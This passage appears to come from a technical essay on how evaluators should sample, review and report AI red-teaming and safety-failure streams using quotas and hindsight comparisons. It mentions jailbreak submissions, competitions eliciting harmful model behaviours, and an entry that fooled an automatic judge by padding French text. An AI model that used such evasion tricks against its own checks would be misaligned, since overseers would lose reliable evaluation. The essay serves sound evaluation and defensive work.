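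The easier benchmarks can be uninformative for max-min coverage. Suppose every item has one label, six of the 12 categories appear only on weekdays, and the other six appear only at weekends. A stream with only weekday or only weekend traffic would leave six categories at zero, so the worst and the average optimum are both zero. If at least 100 items of each category arrive in the actual stream, its optimum is 100 per category, and the quota rule reaches it without any forecast.

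Forecasts can be worth the effort when labels overlap. Devanur and colleagues report that Microsoft used their methods for traffic that changes over time to manage its display advertising from 2011 to 2015, and that revenue rose by about 10%. The system placed advertisements and had far more data than most red teams, so the result shows only that such methods can work on a large commercial stream.

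### A random sample of an adversarial stream

An evaluator might face a worst-case order but have a random sample of the stream beforehand. Hebbar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Algorithms with a Sample*, study policies that see a random fraction p of the items before the rest arrive in any order. One problem they study is set cover, in which items arrive one at a time and the policy must choose sets that cover them at the lowest possible total cost. The cost guarantee in earlier work worsened in proportion to 1/p. The paper replaces this factor with log(1/p) and proves that no fast algorithm can have a better guarantee, up to constants. For a 1% sample, the factor falls from 100 to about 4.6.

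Their theorems apply to set cover, placing facilities and connecting points in a network, but not to max-min selection. A sample would still help with the stream that has a hidden category. A 1% sample would contain about 12 of the 11-label items, so the evaluator would know from the start which category those items lack.

More generally, the evaluator can estimate the total for each label combination from the sample, solve the linear programme and set a quota for each combination. The coverage from these quotas doesn't depend on the order of the stream, as long as enough items of each combination arrive. Errors in the estimates therefore matter most for scarce combinations. If a combination appears 100 times in the sample, its estimated total is typically within about 10% of the truth, but if it appears 12 times, the estimate could easily be off by 30%.

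The sample must be trustworthy. If an adversary can change k of its entries, the factor in Hebbar and colleagues' set-cover guarantee worsens to log(k/p). A group of about k/p items in the stream contributes only k entries to the sample, so changing those entries can hide the whole group. On the stream with a hidden category, replacing about a dozen entries would hide the 1,200 late items and bring back the original bound.

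An evaluator can't sample items that nobody has written yet. Last month's traffic can serve as a substitute only if this month's traffic is similar.

### One policy for both kinds of order

An evaluator who doesn't know whether the order is random or adversarial would want a policy that works in both cases. *Regularized Online Allocation Problems* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2021) proposes one for objectives that combine total reward with a measure such as max-min fairness. The policy keeps a weight for each resource and adjusts the weights after every item, without trying to identify the type of stream. Its loss is of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ items when arrivals are independent, and it guarantees a fixed fraction of the optimum when they are adversarial.

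That fraction depends on the fairness measure and on how much of the budget a single request can use. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Balseiro and colleagues cite an earlier proof, about assigning search queries to advertisers with limited budgets, that no algorithm can have both a vanishing loss on random input and a constant adversarial guarantee that is independent of the data. The bound for random input is also more useful for large budgets than small ones, since $\sqrt{T}$ is about 2,900 for a stream of 8.5 million items.

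For max-min coverage, an evaluator can get cruder guarantees for both worst-case and random order by splitting the budget equally between the quota rule and a learning policy, each selecting items independently of the other. If both select the same item, one slot is left over. When no item has more than s labels, the quota half achieves at least 1/(2s) of the hindsight optimum in any order. When the order is random and coverage is high enough, the learning half achieves nearly half of the optimum.

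On the earlier stream with 1,200 single-label and 1,200 three-label items, this split guarantees every category at least 50 items in any order and about 150 if the stream is shuffled. Spending the whole budget on the quota rule would guarantee each category 100 items in any order. Spending it all on the learning policy would give each about 280 on the shuffled stream, but would guarantee nothing if the order were adversarial. The more confident the evaluator is that the order is random, the more slots they can move from the quotas to the learning policy.

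## Planning and auditing the review of a live stream

Reviewers of a live stream come closest to the setting the theory assumes, but even they can often wait to see what else arrives before choosing.

### Whether the choice can wait

Large developers store much of their traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI model releases, including 700,000 from two weeks in March 2026. They sampled the conversations uniformly from past traffic, so they did not have to accept or reject each one as it arrived. A language model checked the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

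Stored conversations also help when an evaluator has only brief access to a model. Williams and colleagues cut off old conversations at a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An outside evaluator with a week's access could choose the conversations beforehand and spend the week running them. Williams and colleagues found that even WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave informative predictions, though weaker than those from OpenAI's own data.

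A skipped item can stay available for later review even when reviewers fall behind. The US standards agency, NIST, runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, and submissions to it rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Its staff added details such as severity scores to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still couldn't keep up. Since April 2026 they have given priority to entries that meet published criteria. The others stay in the database as "lowest priority", and anyone can email to ask for an entry to be moved up.

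A choice becomes irrevocable when the text expires or when it is too late to question the person who sent it. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day event at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, where 495 participants produced 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, an open language model. The organisers logged every prompt and reply, so the evidence was still available after the event. But the reviewers also told participants in person what their reports lacked, and McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without these conversations.

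Reviewers' time also expires. An evaluator who books a specialist for this week can't save the unused hours for a rare item next month, whereas in the theory the evaluator can use the budget at any time.

If flagged conversations stay on file for seven days, reviewers can collect a week's worth, count the labels and treat the week as a small pool. The only online decision left is how many slots to give each week. Batching doesn't remove the worst-case bounds, but it can help a lot on ordinary traffic.

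### Submitters who flood or adapt

The organisers of a public event partly control the order in which attacks arrive. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successful attacks in a month-long competition held with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants tried to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models, and the organisers released the behaviours in four waves. An evaluator with 1,200 review slots who knows this schedule can reserve 27 for each behaviour. Without reserves, attacks from the first wave could fill every slot.

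According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), automatic judges graded the entries first. Participants could make a limited number of appeals per day to a stronger model, and if that failed, they could ask the institute for a human decision. The mix of categories that human reviewers saw therefore depended partly on which rejections participants thought worth contesting.

Prizes also change the stream. At DEF CON in 2024, most reports concerned how harmful content was filtered. On the first day, the reviewers introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 prizes for evidence of a systematic flaw. McGregor and colleagues write that the smaller prize "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks (prompts that hide a harmful intent) because participants could mass-produce them. By the end of the day, the reviewers had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. One participant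 who had relied on them was frustrated at first, then switched to systematic demonstrations and won several of the larger prizes.

These participants adapted within hours, but they were trying to win prizes, not to deprive a category of reviews. Other categories can still get too few reviews if reviewers take reports in order of arrival, because the best-paid kind of report crowds out the rest.

Last year's stream can also be a poor guide to this year's. In *The pressure* and earlier blog posts, the founder of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, describes how quickly its security reports changed. The share that turned out to be real fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, largely because of AI-generated reports. Submissions dropped sharply after the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Within months they had risen to more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate,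 and their quality was higher than ever.

Quotas limit the damage from a flood of reports. If 5,000 jailbreak reports arrive, they can take only the 100 slots reserved for jailbreaks. But the first 100 may all be worthless. At a confirmation rate of 5%, the evaluator should expect about five real ones. Choosing at random from each week's reports removes the advantage of submitting early but not of submitting many reports, so the evaluator also needs a limit per submitter. The curl founder's wish list for a reporting system includes rate limits.

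An easy first check can save slots for reports worth a full review. McGregor and colleagues fully reviewed only the reports that had passed easier checks, and sent most reports back at the first stage. This screening is getting harder because AI-written reports often look convincing. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bug bounty reports fail, predicts that reviewers will depend less on surface cues and more on checking evidence, for example by reproducing the attack.

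Some programmes close a category. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that on 1 October Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty, after a rise in automated submissions that were mostly invalid. Closing a category removes its items from the stream, so the category would look empty in a comparison with hindsight. An evaluator who closes a category should record it as closed.

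### Counting labels and forecasting the rarest category

The number of labels per item depends on how the programme collects its items. At an earlier DEF CON, in 2023, participants picked one of 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit-card number, before they started a conversation. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge* data lists 17,469 conversations, which is also the sum of the counts for the 21 challenges. Each conversation therefore has one label, which the evaluator knows without reading the conversation, and the quota rule is optimal whatever order the conversations arrive in.

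An ordinary chat can fall under more than one harm category. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) counts a conversation on the gaming platform under several categories if, for instance, grooming occurs together with a request for personal information. An evaluator can label a few hundred past items to estimate how common these overlaps are. If no item has more than three labels, quotas still guarantee at least a third of the hindsight optimum.

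The evaluator also needs a forecast for the rarest category. Williams and colleagues report that, in ordinary use, GPT-5.4 produced about 274 failures per 100,000 replies across nine kinds of harmful content. At that rate, a uniform sample of 1,200 replies would contain about three failures across all nine kinds combined.

Suppose instead that a filter finds every failure in 700,000 replies and passes them to reviewers with 1,200 slots. If each failure has one label, the reviewers receive about 1,919 failures. An even split gives each of the nine categories 133 slots. The table shows five of the nine categories.

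| Category | Failures per 100,000 replies | Expected in 700,000 replies | In a random 1,200 of the flagged replies | With quotas of 133 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 771 | 482 | 133 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 273 | 171 | 133 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 111 | 70 | 111 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 32 | 20 | 32 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 26 | 16 | 26 |

With quotas, reviewers would see all 26 self-harm failures, and about 370 slots would be left over. Collecting 100 self-harm failures would take about 2.7 million replies. An evaluator who learns this in advance can commission written tests for self-harm instead of waiting for examples to appear in the stream.

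Forecasts for rare categories can be far off. The rate of extremism failures went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 for the next three models. Someone planning for 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies from the previous model's rate would have expected about six such failures instead of 32. Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may partly explain this.

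A kind of harm that isn't on the list has no quota. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. Allowing for up to ten new types, they calculated that 700,000 conversations were enough to detect, with 95% confidence, all those that occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations, or about 20 expected cases in the sample. A rarer type could easily appear fewer than ten times and be missed.

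### Twelve quotas and a shortage of privacy items

In the running example, each of the 12 categories has a quota of 100. Suppose the review lasts four weeks, every item has one label, and reviewers must accept or reject each item on arrival. After three weeks, only 30 privacy items have arrived, about ten a week, while the other 11 quotas are full. The evaluator has 70 slots left, all reserved for privacy.

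Keeping all 70 slots until the end is the safest choice for privacy, but about 60 would probably go unused. The evaluator could keep 30, three times the usual weekly number of privacy items, and release the other 40 at the start of the fourth week. The released slots can't raise the lowest category count, so they can go to the most serious items from the other categories. If ten more privacy items arrive, reviewers accept them all, and privacy ends with 40. The remaining 20 slots can go to other items in the final hours.

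The early release is a mistake if a password leak makes the news and 60 privacy items arrive in the fourth week. Reviewers accept the first 30 and must turn away the rest, so privacy ends with 60 of the 90 available items. If privacy items arrived independently at a steady rate, the chance of more than 30 in a week would be below one in 10,000. Real traffic has bursts, so this calculation can make an early release look much safer than it is.

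Both problems disappear if reviewers can choose a week at a time. Suppose flagged text stays on file for seven days, and the team reviews 300 items at the end of each week. In the first three weeks, they take all 30 privacy items and divide the other 870 slots among the remaining categories, which gives each about 79. At the end of the fourth week, they see all 60 new privacy items before choosing, so they take them all and use the other 240 slots to bring the remaining categories to about 101 each. Privacy ends with 90 items, the most possible, and the team uses every slot.

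### Comparing the sample with hindsight

After the review, the evaluator can calculate the hindsight optimum, OPT, even if the company has deleted the rejected text, as long as someone recorded the labels. The calculation uses the earlier linear programme, where each variable is the number of items selected with a given label combination and can't exceed the number that arrived with it.

If every item has one label, no software is necessary, because OPT is the smaller of K/d and the number of arrivals in the scarcest category. The realised ratio compares the actual sample with this optimum:

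$$\text{realised ratio} = \frac{\min_k n_k}{\text{OPT}}$$

where $n_k$ is again the coverage of category k. The competitive ratio is a guarantee for all streams, while the realised ratio describes one sample from one stream.

The table applies it to three outcomes for privacy in the running example, assuming that every other category has plenty of items and gets at least as many reviews as privacy. In the last row, 2% of a long stream concerns privacy and the evaluator reviews items without quotas.

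| Privacy items that arrived | Hindsight optimum | Privacy items reviewed | Realised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 90 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 24 | 0.24 |

The first sample is uneven, but no selection policy could have improved the minimum, because only 40 privacy items existed. In the second, the minimum was a third lower than it could have been. Comparing both samples with an even split of 100 would make the first look worse than the second, although only the second was poorly selected.

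An even sample can also have a low ratio if overlapping labels would have allowed more coverage, so the ratio needs to appear next to the counts.

The realised ratio depends only on the lowest count, so it can be high even when other categories are neglected. Suppose 40 privacy items and 5,000 violent-crime items arrived, and reviewers read 40 of each. The ratio is still 1. If each item has one label, the evaluator can catch this by dividing each category's coverage by the smaller of K/d and the number of items that arrived in it. With K/d = 100, privacy scores 40/40 = 1 and violent crime scores 40/100 = 0.4.

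The 2023 DEF CON data allows the same calculation for a real stream. Of its 17,469 conversations, 2,350 were on credit-card extraction and 191 were on overcorrection, where participants tried to make a model answer similar questions inconsistently when one concerned a minority group. A random sample of 1,200 would include about 161 on credit cards and 13 on overcorrection. With hindsight, each of the 21 challenges could have had 57, so the realised ratio would be about 13/57, or 0.23. A quota of 57 per challenge would have raised the ratio to 1 without any forecast.

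### Errors that make coverage look better

All these calculations depend on the labels. If an automatic labeller is right 80% of the time, a privacy quota of 100 contains about 80 true privacy items, provided that all categories are equally common and the errors are spread evenly, but the evaluator's records would still list 100. Some privacy items will be mislabelled and end up in other quotas, so reviewers should record the correct label of everything they read.

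Rare categories fare much worse with the same labeller. If 200 of 10,000 items concern privacy, the labeller recognises 160 of them but also mislabels 1,960 of the other 9,800. If these errors are spread evenly over the 11 wrong categories, 178 of them are labelled privacy. Only 160 of the 338 items labelled privacy are then correct, so a quota of 100 contains about 47 privacy items. The other quotas contain about five more. The realised ratio is therefore about 0.52, although the ratio calculated from the automatic labels is 1.

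People also learn what an automatic judge accepts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes entries that passed the automatic judges without meeting the criteria. In one case, the judge checked for a minimum length of French text, and the entry reached it by repeating a French word that resembles an English one.

Items that a filter misses aren't counted in the stream's totals, so they can't lower the ratio. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* treats its figures for unsafe interactions as lower bounds because its method misses at least one unsafe message in four. If a filter misses a quarter of privacy items and flags 40, about 53 occurred. Reviewing all 40 gives an apparent ratio of 1, but the true ratio is 0.75.

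Reading a few unflagged conversations is a weak check. If an evaluator reads 100 chosen at random from a million and finds them all harmless, up to about 3% of the million, or 30,000 conversations, could still be harmful. A second filter that works differently, or a search through user complaints, is more likely to find harmful conversations that the first filter missed. Neither gives a complete count, so the evaluator should report the result as a ratio among flagged conversations.

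Merging categories can hide a gap in one of them. The organisers of the 2023 event linked each challenge to one or more principles from the US government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In the random sample of 1,200 conversations, about 410 would fall under algorithmic discrimination, but that heading combines 11 challenges, and one of them, overcorrection, has only 13 conversations.

Duplicates inflate coverage too, and *From Reviewers' Lens* notes that bug bounty platforms receive many reports of the same underlying problem.

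### What to disclose

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of past exercises, found no common protocol for reporting their results. For a sample from a live stream, readers need enough information to tell scarcity from poor selection and to judge the labels:

- **The stream.** The report should give the dates, the number of items that arrived and the traffic it leaves out. Williams and colleagues, for example, exclude temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so their rates may not hold there.
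- **The selection rule.** This includes the quotas, any limit per submitter, and the date and reason for each change. Jailbreak reports at DEF CON in 2024 faced different standards on the first and second days.
- **Counts for each category.** At the finest level, the evaluator should state how many items arrived, how many reviewers read, and how many were valid and distinct. A category that closed during the period needs a note. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on a test of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, accounts for all 113 bounty reports: 17 were not applicable, nine attacked the wrong subject, two had been replaced by later versions, and 85 remained.
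- **The comparison with hindsight.** Besides the optimum and the realised ratio, the evaluator should publish the number of arrivals with each label combination, so that others can repeat the calculation without seeing private text.
- **Labelling errors.** Readers need the share of wrong labels and the estimated share of missed items in each category, with the size of the human-checked sample behind them.
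- **Unreviewed and rejected items.** NIST's status labels tell users which entries are waiting. The curl founder wants to publish every report once the team has dealt with it, including the invalid ones, which would let outsiders check the rejections.

The evaluator should publish the counts only after the review period ends. If submitters saw them earlier, they would know which quotas still had room, and some might relabel their reports to fit.
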